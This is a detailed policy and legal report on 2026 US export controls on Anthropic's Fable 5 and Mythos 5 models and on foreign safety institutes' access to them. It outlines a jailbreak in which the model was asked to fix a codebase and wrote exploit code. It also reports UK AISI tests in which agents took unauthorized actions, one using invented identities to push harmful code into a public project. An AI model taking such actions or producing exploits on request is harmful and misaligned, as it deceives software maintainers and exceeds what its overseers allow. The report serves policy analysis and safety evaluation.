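David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who defended the order, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of appeals to the company had failed.

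In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two reasons are compatible because a foreign intelligence service could exploit a jailbreak. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic protected mainly by choosing who could use it. Concern about those users would better explain its inclusion. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials thought some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

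Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. On 12 June, the company described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

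These comparisons are the best public evidence about the jailbreak, and they favor Anthropic, although the company was testing its own claim. If a small, older model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from a foreign intelligence service. The administration has not published comparable results. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

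Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June at the government's request. Anthropic was the only developer known to have faced a license requirement.

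### Easing and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. Officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns.

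On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to have Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained under the original order, even though its safeguards were stronger than Mythos 5's.

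South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) counts more than 100 companies and institutions on the list, including many large corporations. All were American, which is odd for an exemption from export controls. An American company is not a foreign person, so Anthropic had never needed a license to give one the model inside the United States. The exemption mattered legally for the companies' foreign employees and any offices abroad, and in practice it gave Anthropic a list of customers the government had approved.

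Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. He said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the "alignment" of Fable 5 with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

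Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give designated agencies expanded access, before release, to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards. It also promised staff, computing power and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. It made no similar commitments to foreign governments in that announcement.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again to a set of American organizations, but Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The export license requirement had ended by then, so these partners were waiting for an informal understanding between the company and the government.

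### "Is informed" letters

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that often precedes a regulation. Most license requirements instead come from published rules that apply to every exporter.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that wider public restrictions often follow. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about chips for China in 2025.

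Lutnick used the same procedure for a far broader restriction, requiring a license for every foreign person rather than for a few named suspicious customers. The secrecy of these letters is a particular problem for foreign governments, which may be unable to read the rule that excludes them. Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

Before the order, Just Security had pointed to Commerce's power to send letters about weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited a regulation on military intelligence and a statute on emerging technology.

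### The rule on military intelligence

The regulation is section 744.22 of the EAR. According to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22*, it forbids unlicensed exports if the exporter knows an item is intended for a military-intelligence use or user in a listed country. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group that includes Iran and North Korea.

Paragraph (b) allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a license by individual notice, even if the exporter has no such knowledge. BIS can do this when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence work in those countries.

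Parts of the order fit this rule well. The rule applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce did not need a control list entry for the models. It expressly allows Commerce to send a letter to one company. It also covers diversion, so Commerce can require a license for a shipment to a third country if the item is likely to be passed on to China.

The worldwide scope is much harder to justify. Paragraph (b) covers "specific exports", and the risk must involve one of the listed countries. Commerce would have to argue that every foreign person posed an unacceptable risk of diversion. That argument has some force for anonymous users of Fable 5, since a Chinese agency could pose as a British customer and Anthropic had no quick way to check. It has very little force for UK AISI, which Anthropic knew well and which works with Britain's intelligence agencies.

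The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of this rule odd and says Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A letter requiring licenses for users in the listed countries and for customers Anthropic could not identify would have been easier to defend.

### The statute on emerging technology

The other authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text on FindLaw permits interim controls, for example "by informing a person that a license is required". The provision lists no countries, so it suits a worldwide requirement better than section 744.22 does.

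However, it covers only technology that the government has identified under subsection (a) of the same statute. That subsection requires a process in which several departments consider how well export controls would limit the technology's spread abroad, with a period for public notice and comment. Neither the Harvard Law Review nor the news reports on the letter mention any such process for Anthropic's models, which had been out for only three days.

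Commerce could answer that Congress allowed interim controls so that it would not have to wait for public comment. But the statute applies those controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The more natural reading is that the government first identifies a technology and can then send letters while it writes a full regulation. Commerce's case would be stronger if it had already identified advanced AI models as a class.

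BIS has usually named such technologies publicly. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* explains that the agency now labels each one a "Section 1758 technology", after the provision's number in ECRA, and discusses a proposal on four toxins. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its emerging-technology power before June 2026. BIS had already made determinations under the provision, so the expert probably meant that Commerce had never used it in a private letter.

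Section 744.22 and the statute leave gaps even when cited together. Section 744.22 can be applied to any item, but only because of risks in certain countries, while the statute applies worldwide and is limited to technology the government has identified. Both cover only exports, reexports and transfers, so they apply to ordinary use of a hosted model only if that use counts as an export. BIS's published reasoning makes that doubtful.

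Other laws would have had problems too. The Harvard Law Review considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, as an alternative. IEEPA deals with services more directly than the EAR do, and Treasury already uses it to prohibit supplying some cloud services to Russia. But it does not allow the President to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The control list entry for model weights, 4E091, would not have helped Commerce either, because it did not restrict hosted access.

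### Questions in Congress

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve "is informed" letters.

This answer works for section 744.22, which lets BIS act alone, but it does not cover the emerging-technology statute, which requires an interagency process before Commerce can impose a control.

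Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It is therefore unclear what assessment, if any, CAISI had given Commerce before 12 June.

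Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models.

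Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a system can be. Cooperation may offer little protection, since Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable 5 before it received the letter.

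### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

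As an American company, Legion did not need a license to use Fable 5 in the United States, so the government could argue that Anthropic's decision to shut down the service caused the harm. ECRA also exempts Commerce's actions under it from ordinary judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821), so Legion would have to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

The end of the order also created a problem for Legion's case, because federal courts do not usually decide disputes that are over, and Legion could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Legion could reply that Commerce can still send another letter, and Kessler's remark about BIS's tools would support that argument. There is no public report of a ruling or dismissal, so the legality of the order remains unsettled.

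### What governments lost

The table shows who needed a license to receive Mythos 5, assuming that Commerce was right to treat access as an export.

| Recipient | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | License needed | License needed | No license |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | License needed | No license | No license |
| Foreign employee of a listed American organization | License needed | No license | No license |
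| Foreign employee of an unlisted American organization | License needed | License needed | No license |
| National Security Agency, in the United States | No license | No license | No license |

UK AISI very likely lost access to both models on 12 June, because Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. But no published account confirms this or mentions a license for the institute. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) refers to restrictions on safety institutes outside the United States without naming any. The order covered only the two new models, so it did not prevent the institute from using the earlier Mythos model it had received in April, or stop Anthropic from sending test results that were not subject to other controls.

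The British government asked for an exemption within days. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street officials contacted several parts of the US administration but made little progress because Washington worried about the technology's security abroad. Prime Minister Keir Starmer was due to meet President Trump at the G7 summit that week. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that another country's decision had cut everyone in Britain off from the most advanced AI, and called for more "sovereign AI capability". There is no report that Britain received an exemption before the order ended for everyone.

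No foreign government appears to have been on the list of 26 June either. Chatham House describes all the approved recipients as American. This conclusion rests on press and think-tank accounts, because Commerce did not announce the names. Fatimah (2026) notes in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies were on the list. Semafor reports that governments outside the United States did not know when they would get access. The EU had particular reason for frustration, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and withdrew the offer days later.

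The shutdown affected US agencies too. Defense One reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. A US official cited by The Economist's defense editor said the same of the agency's red teams, which test the security of internal networks, because their permission to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The NSA, as an American agency, needed no export license to use the model at home, but it lost access because Anthropic had shut the service down for everyone. One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

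The University of Surrey published a paper in response to the order, recommending that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic could not have helped UK AISI in June, because the company had to obey the order. An agreement with the US government might have secured an exemption, but it would not have obliged Anthropic to offer its models for testing. In September, after the order had ended, the company reportedly left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1.

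## Lawful routes for giving a foreign government access

A developer can ordinarily send closed model weights to Britain without a license, but may need one to send an explanation of a new cyberattack or the answer key to a test on pathogens. License exceptions cover some of this material. These exceptions would matter much more if BIS put models back on the control list.

### License exceptions for allied governments

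eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* sets limits that apply to every license exception. For example, a company whose right to use an exception BIS has suspended cannot rely on it. The exceptions most useful to an allied evaluator are known as GOV, ACE and STA.

One part of **GOV** covers "cooperating governments", which eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* defines as the national governments of Singapore, Taiwan and the countries in Country Group A:1. Group A:1 includes Britain and most other close US allies, but not Kenya. Any civilian or military agency of these governments qualifies if it receives the item for official use within a cooperating government's territory.

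The EU AI Office probably does not qualify. An intergovernmental body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and Cyprus, an EU member, is not one.

This part of GOV excludes encryption and cybersecurity items, items controlled for nuclear reasons, and some sensitive military and dual-use items. It does not exclude technology for producing listed pathogens. On a plain reading, a developer would therefore not need a license to send UK AISI a biology answer key that falls under 1E001. This is surprising because BIS expressly bars most of the same technology from STA. A careful developer would ask BIS to confirm this reading first.

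ACE covers the cybersecurity items that GOV leaves out. Under eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, government users include government-run research institutions and international organizations. ACE bars government users in certain country groups. Britain is not in any of those groups, so the EAR's classification of science agencies as "more sensitive" users does not affect its eligibility. Kenya is not in them either, so its evaluators can use ACE even though they cannot use GOV.

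**Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)** covers many items controlled for national security and certain other reasons when they go to close partners in Country Group A:5. eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* requires the exporter to tell the recipient how the item is classified. Private recipients must sign a statement accepting conditions, but governments in this group do not have to. STA does not cover encryption items.

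The British institute's Indian employee can read controlled source code in London but needs separate permission to read it in California. The developer could also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to share the code during a visit to California, if the code is controlled only for national security reasons. The developer would have to give the employee written notice of the limits on sharing the code further.

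GOV and ACE also cover reexports and transfers within a country. UK AISI could pass a controlled document to a British intelligence agency or to Singapore's institute if that transfer also met the exceptions' conditions.

### Individual licenses

If no exception fits, the developer can apply to BIS for a license that names the item, the recipient and the intended use. Executive Order 12981 and section 750.4 of the EAR set the timetable. BIS has nine days to decide the application, return it or refer it to other agencies, usually State, Defense and Energy. Those agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case can go through several interagency committees and ultimately to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time the government spends waiting for certain information.

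A license usually lasts four years, so an institute that expects to receive similar material repeatedly could ask the developer to apply for one license covering all of it, instead of a new one before each test. If the developer applied shortly before a model's release, the license could easily arrive too late. Even an uncontested application could take 39 days, more than twice as long as the June 2026 order lasted.

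### The ITAR exemption for Britain and Australia

Under eCFR's *§ 126.7 Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, a separate State Department exemption lets eligible parties in the United States, Britain and Australia exchange defense articles and services without a license, subject to conditions. According to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the department introduced the exemption through an interim rule in August 2024 and has since finalized the rule with changes.

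The exemption covers help as well as documents, so an American specialist could use it to explain to an eligible British body why a model's answer about a weapon was wrong. But the exemption excludes some technologies, and the parties would have to check that the subject is covered. UK AISI would also have to confirm that it is an eligible recipient.

Giving the same help to an institute in Japan or France would ordinarily require a State Department license. The exemption does not replace permission under the EAR or Part 810, and it does not allow anyone to share Restricted Data about nuclear weapons.

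### Routes open under the June 2026 letter

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", which seems to rule out exceptions. But section 744.22, one of the rules he cited, contains an exception. According to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, this is the part of License Exception GOV that covers transfers by or to US agencies.

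The table shows which routes could have given UK AISI access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while the original order applied, assuming such access counted as an export.

| Route | Open? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GOV, cooperating governments | No | Section 744.22 does not accept this part of GOV |
| GOV, US agencies | Possibly | Section 744.22 accepts it, but Lutnick also cited a separate statute |
| ACE | No | It covers only listed cybersecurity items |
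| STA | No | Its text rules out use against any part 744 requirement |
| Individual license | Yes | The letter required one |
| ITAR exemption | No | It does not lift requirements under the EAR |

The letter restricted the models themselves. Anthropic could still have used ACE to send UK AISI a controlled transcript from an earlier cyber test.

The route through US agencies was the most promising for a quick test. GOV allows an agency to send items abroad for its own official use, or to carry out a lawful US program with a foreign government. CAISI could have obtained a model from Anthropic in the United States without an export and used it in a joint test with UK AISI. But an agency cannot use this part of GOV to act merely as a "transmittal agent" for a private company, so CAISI could not have just forwarded the weights to London on Anthropic's behalf.

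Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint AI testing in 2024. It is unclear whether the memorandum would meet GOV's requirement for a program authorized by law and under the President's control. A specific agreement on testing restricted models would be a safer basis.

Another part of GOV lets a company send items abroad to support such a program if the company has a contract with a US agency and written permission that names the recipients and material. This part could work well for regular joint tests under ordinary controls, but it excludes chemical and biological items. It is also not available under section 744.22, so it could not have overcome the June letter.

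### Testing without transferring controlled material

Developers can also arrange a test so that less controlled material leaves the United States.

**Hosted access.** Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS's three opinions on cloud services, which companies widely rely on, were still on the agency's website after the June order. Hosted access suits many tests of what a model can do, but the evaluator usually cannot inspect the weights or activations. The developer can also end the test by closing the account, and can see the evaluator's private questions unless the two agree on a way to hide them.

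**Machines in the United States.** A British evaluator could examine the model in a secure room in California. Nothing would have to cross the border, but showing the evaluator controlled technology or source code would still be a deemed export. This can allow deeper inspection than an ordinary account, but the evaluator gives up some independence because the developer controls the room, the equipment and what the visitor may take home. The June order covered deemed exports, so it would still have applied to a visit.

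**Tests run by the developer.** The institute can send its questions to the developer, which runs them and returns the results. The institute then has to trust that the developer used the right model, set up the test properly and tried hard to get the model's best performance. It also reveals its questions, which the developer could use in training. Full logs would make the results easier to check, but sending them might bring back the export problem the arrangement was meant to avoid.

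CAISI could run the tests itself. As a US government tester, it is more independent of the developer and can receive controlled material without an export. If its results contain controlled information, License Exception GOV may allow it to share them with Britain as part of a joint program. UK AISI would still depend on the US government's choice of methods and on what it was willing to release. CAISI would also need enough staff to run the tests.

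Sharing scores without transcripts seldom requires a license and lets evaluators compare models, but scores are a weaker check than transcripts. A reviewer in the United States could examine a sample of transcripts on the British institute's behalf, though the institute would then depend on that reviewer's judgment.

**Encrypted storage.** Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it stays end-to-end encrypted and meets the rule's security conditions. The owner may not intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of controlled weights in London, but giving UK AISI the key would require the same permission as giving it the weights.

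Encrypted storage would save time if a license arrived shortly before a test, but the institute could not test the model while it was encrypted. Some chips can decrypt and run a model inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. Section 734.18 may not cover this, because the weights would be unencrypted while the model ran.

Hosted access is the best of these arrangements if the institute mainly wants to know whether a model can perform dangerous tasks. Studying how the model works may require going to the United States. Having CAISI run the tests is most useful when US rules or secrecy prevent the institute from using the model at all.

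### RUSI's framework for secure access

Hurel and colleagues' 2026 framework deals with the security of access. It rates kinds of access as low, medium or high risk for particular problems, such as theft of the model, stolen passwords or accidental disclosure. The researchers drew on three workshops and consultations with individual experts to develop the framework. They based the ratings on research, reported incidents and expert judgment, and describe them as indicative.

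The framework rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could remove safeguards or insert hidden behavior. Permission to read them carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries carry less risk overall, although they can help someone find ways around the safeguards. Evaluation data also has a relatively low overall risk rating but a high risk of accidental exposure.

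For each problem, the framework suggests technical, procedural and contractual protections. For example, an evaluator's password could expire when a test ends. The developer could keep weights in a protected environment and review a log of each session. A contract could require the evaluator to destroy its data and report dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours.

These measures can affect an evaluator's independence. The evaluator may not want the developer to read logs that reveal its private tests. A security team could check the logs for signs of theft without passing the test questions to the people who train the model, but the parties would have to agree on this in advance.

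The researchers also want developers and evaluators to use the same terms for levels of access, agree on standards for granting and ending access, and share lessons from security incidents. Government institutes could adopt most of the framework's protections, but they would need extra rules for classified information and for sharing with intelligence agencies.

The framework does not propose a standing list of approved government evaluators. The ITAR exemption, which covers eligible parties in three countries, is one model for such a list. Commerce also named approved partners in its letter of 26 June, but it could change that list at any time.

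A list for AI evaluators could cover which institutes qualify, what they may receive and how they must protect it. To prevent another sudden exclusion, Commerce would also have to say whether the permission continues when it sends a developer a letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models of concern under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. BIS could include an exception for listed evaluators in that control, and foreign governments could read the terms.

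### Objections to easier access

A leak is the most serious risk when weights leave the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA model, which the company gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A government institute may have better security than a university laboratory, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies.

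The risk of theft is a good reason to limit copies of weights, but a weaker one for refusing hosted access. A developer can close an evaluator's account if someone steals the password, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The risk from sharing transcripts falls between the two, because a developer can leave out the most dangerous details.

The US government would also lose some leverage over its allies if it guaranteed them access. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that sudden restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or use open Chinese ones. It reports that companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK have announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" in Britain, and that Singapore's national program is building on Alibaba's Qwen.

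The reply is persuasive in the long run, but RUSI itself doubts that these efforts will bring full independence, so the United States will probably keep considerable leverage for now. It could also exempt evaluators and keep most of that leverage, because an agreement that protects access for safety tests need not promise British companies access to the same models.

Some allies would still get better terms than others. GOV covers Singapore but not Kenya, and the special ITAR exemption covers Britain and Australia but not Japan. This can be justified if some institutes protect sensitive material better, but the country lists do not directly measure how well they protect it. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded access and asks who sets the grades, on what published criteria, and how those left out can challenge the decision. Published security standards that any government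 could try to meet would be fairer than relying on alliances alone, though they would still favor rich countries that can afford secure buildings and specialist staff.

### The London case resolved

UK AISI has asked the Californian developer for an unreleased model and the transcripts of its cyber tests. Assume that BIS has sent the developer no letter, that no prohibited use or user is involved and that the tests concerned ordinary commercial software. In December 2026, these are the shortest lawful routes:

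| Request | Shortest route |
|---|---|
| Use of the model on the developer's servers | No license |
| Copy of the weights | No license if EAR99 |
| Routine commands and failed attempts in the transcripts | No license if EAR99 |
| Unpublished explanation of a working attack | ACE if it falls under 4E001.c |

The developer can open the account as soon as it and the foreign government agree on terms, even if the safeguards are turned off, but it needs a plan for answers that contain controlled information. License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) could cover answers about intrusion software. For a test on weapons, the parties should settle any questions about ITAR and nuclear export controls before anyone sends a prompt.

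If hosted access is enough, the institute has little reason to ask for the weights and take on the burden of protecting them. If it needs the weights to study the model's internal workings, export law is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but the developer may still refuse.

For the transcripts, the developer should separate the explanation of the attack from the rest and record why it is using ACE. The institute should confirm in writing that it will test the attack only on systems it has permission to use. It can then share the material with its American red team leader and other staff, after checking the rules on deemed reexports for any third-country nationals who will see the controlled part.

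UK AISI should also ask the developer to confirm that it has received no letter from BIS restricting the transfer, because the institute cannot look this up. If a letter like the one in June arrived during the test, the developer would probably suspend the account. The institute would then need an individual license or a joint test through a US agency. A joint test would be much quicker if the two governments had already agreed on the terms.

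## How far export controls explain foreign evaluators' lack of access

Under BIS's published reasoning, a developer could let UK AISI use a hosted model without an export license at any point in 2026, except during the 18 days of the June order. The institute's access still changed several times that year. Comparing what evaluators received with the export rules in force at the time gives a rough test of how much the rules affected access.

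### UK AISI's access before September

Anthropic gave the institute unusually deep access before 2026. In September 2025, the company said government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). They also worked with early safeguards and data on the classifiers that enforce them. The control on closed weights existed at the time, though Commerce was not enforcing it.

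The New York Times reports that UK AISI was the only foreign government body to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Quartz (2026) reports that UK AISI also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch. The institute was testing Mythos 5 again in July, after the order ended. Anthropic was still limiting the model to selected American organizations at the time, so it seems to have made an exception for the institute. In the July tests, UK AISI connected the agents to the internet and ran them without the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic also credits the institute with cyber tests of Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released that summer.

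### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organizations got access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

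Anthropic has not publicly explained why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add US and foreign partners (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model credits METR, an American research group, with outside testing and does not mention UK AISI.

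Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public on the same day with stronger safeguards. British testers, like any customer, could therefore use the underlying model after launch. They did not get the version with fewer safeguards or the chance to report problems before release.

Ticong reports that in July, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent used invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. UK AISI, which had found the problem, could not check this improvement before launch.

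Two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. UK AISI tested the model before release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Two American companies thus treated the same evaluator differently in the same week, under the same published export rules. A private letter from BIS to Anthropic could explain the difference, and outsiders cannot rule one out. But Anthropic had announced the June order immediately. In September it also released a model with the same weights worldwide, so any such letter would have had to restrict only the Mythos version.

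### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

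The request is well documented, but its connection to Mythos 5.1 is not. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico reported more cautiously that the company appeared to have complied so far. Neither gives a date for the request.

A senior administration official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy already applied to Mythos 5.1 and should also have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before release. American testers may have finished testing that model sooner, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

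The administration dropped the request by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher reports that this restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times wrote that developers could now share models "without running afoul of" the administration. Commerce had not changed any published export rule on models in the meantime. If the request already covered Mythos 5.1, UK AISI went without access for about 40 days, not 17.

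Access had returned by November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the model's system card includes a section on UK AISI's testing, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers usually publish system cards at launch, so the institute probably tested the model before release, though it is unclear how deeply. Anthropic also invites organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In December, UK AISI reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off.

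### ENISA and the other institutes

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in early September after months of talks, but it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The June order caused the EU to lose an earlier offer of access, but it explains little of the delay because ENISA waited about two more months after the order ended.

The control on weights does not explain ENISA's treatment either. It would have applied equally to all closed models above the compute threshold, and it never covered hosted use. ENISA is based in Athens, and Greece was not among the 19 places whose organizations could receive weights without a license. Yet ENISA was testing Mythos 5 while UK AISI, which had a stronger position under the rule, was waiting for Mythos 5.1.

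Japan, Canada and Australia were on the same list as Britain, but their institutes did not receive Mythos Preview for safety testing in April. A more likely reason than export controls is that Anthropic wanted few outside testers and chose the institute with the most staff and money.

The international network of institutes has also tested models jointly. Its first exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published. A later exercise led by Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The EAR does not cover published weights, so members could share them without a license. However, the use of open models does not show that export law kept closed ones out of the exercises. The first exercise predated BIS's control on closed weights, and an open model lets every institute run an identical copy when comparing test methods.

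### The cases compared

| Date in 2026 | Model | Evaluator | Access | Known export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Tested its cyber abilities | Weights control, unenforced |
| Before 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Tested before release | Weights control, unenforced |
| 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All foreign evaluators | Very likely none | License for every foreign person |
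| July | Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Tested without cyber safeguards | Weights control, unenforced |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | Weights control, unenforced |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Tested before release | Weights control, unenforced |
| September | Mythos 5 and 5.1 | ENISA | Mythos 5 only | Weights control, unenforced |
| Late September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | UK AISI | White House asked developers to withhold them | Weights control, unenforced |
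| By 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Tested, depth unclear | Weights control, unenforced |
| Reported in December | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Tested with safeguards off | Weights control, removed on 19 November |

June was the only month in which a known change in export rules coincided with a change in access. In the other months, access varied while the published rules stayed the same, so something other than a change in those rules must explain the variation. The comparison is limited because it covers two developers and mostly one evaluator, and it relies heavily on press reports.

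### What is documented and what is suspected

| Exclusion | Documented cause | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Other foreign governments from Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose the recipients | Doubts about capacity or security |
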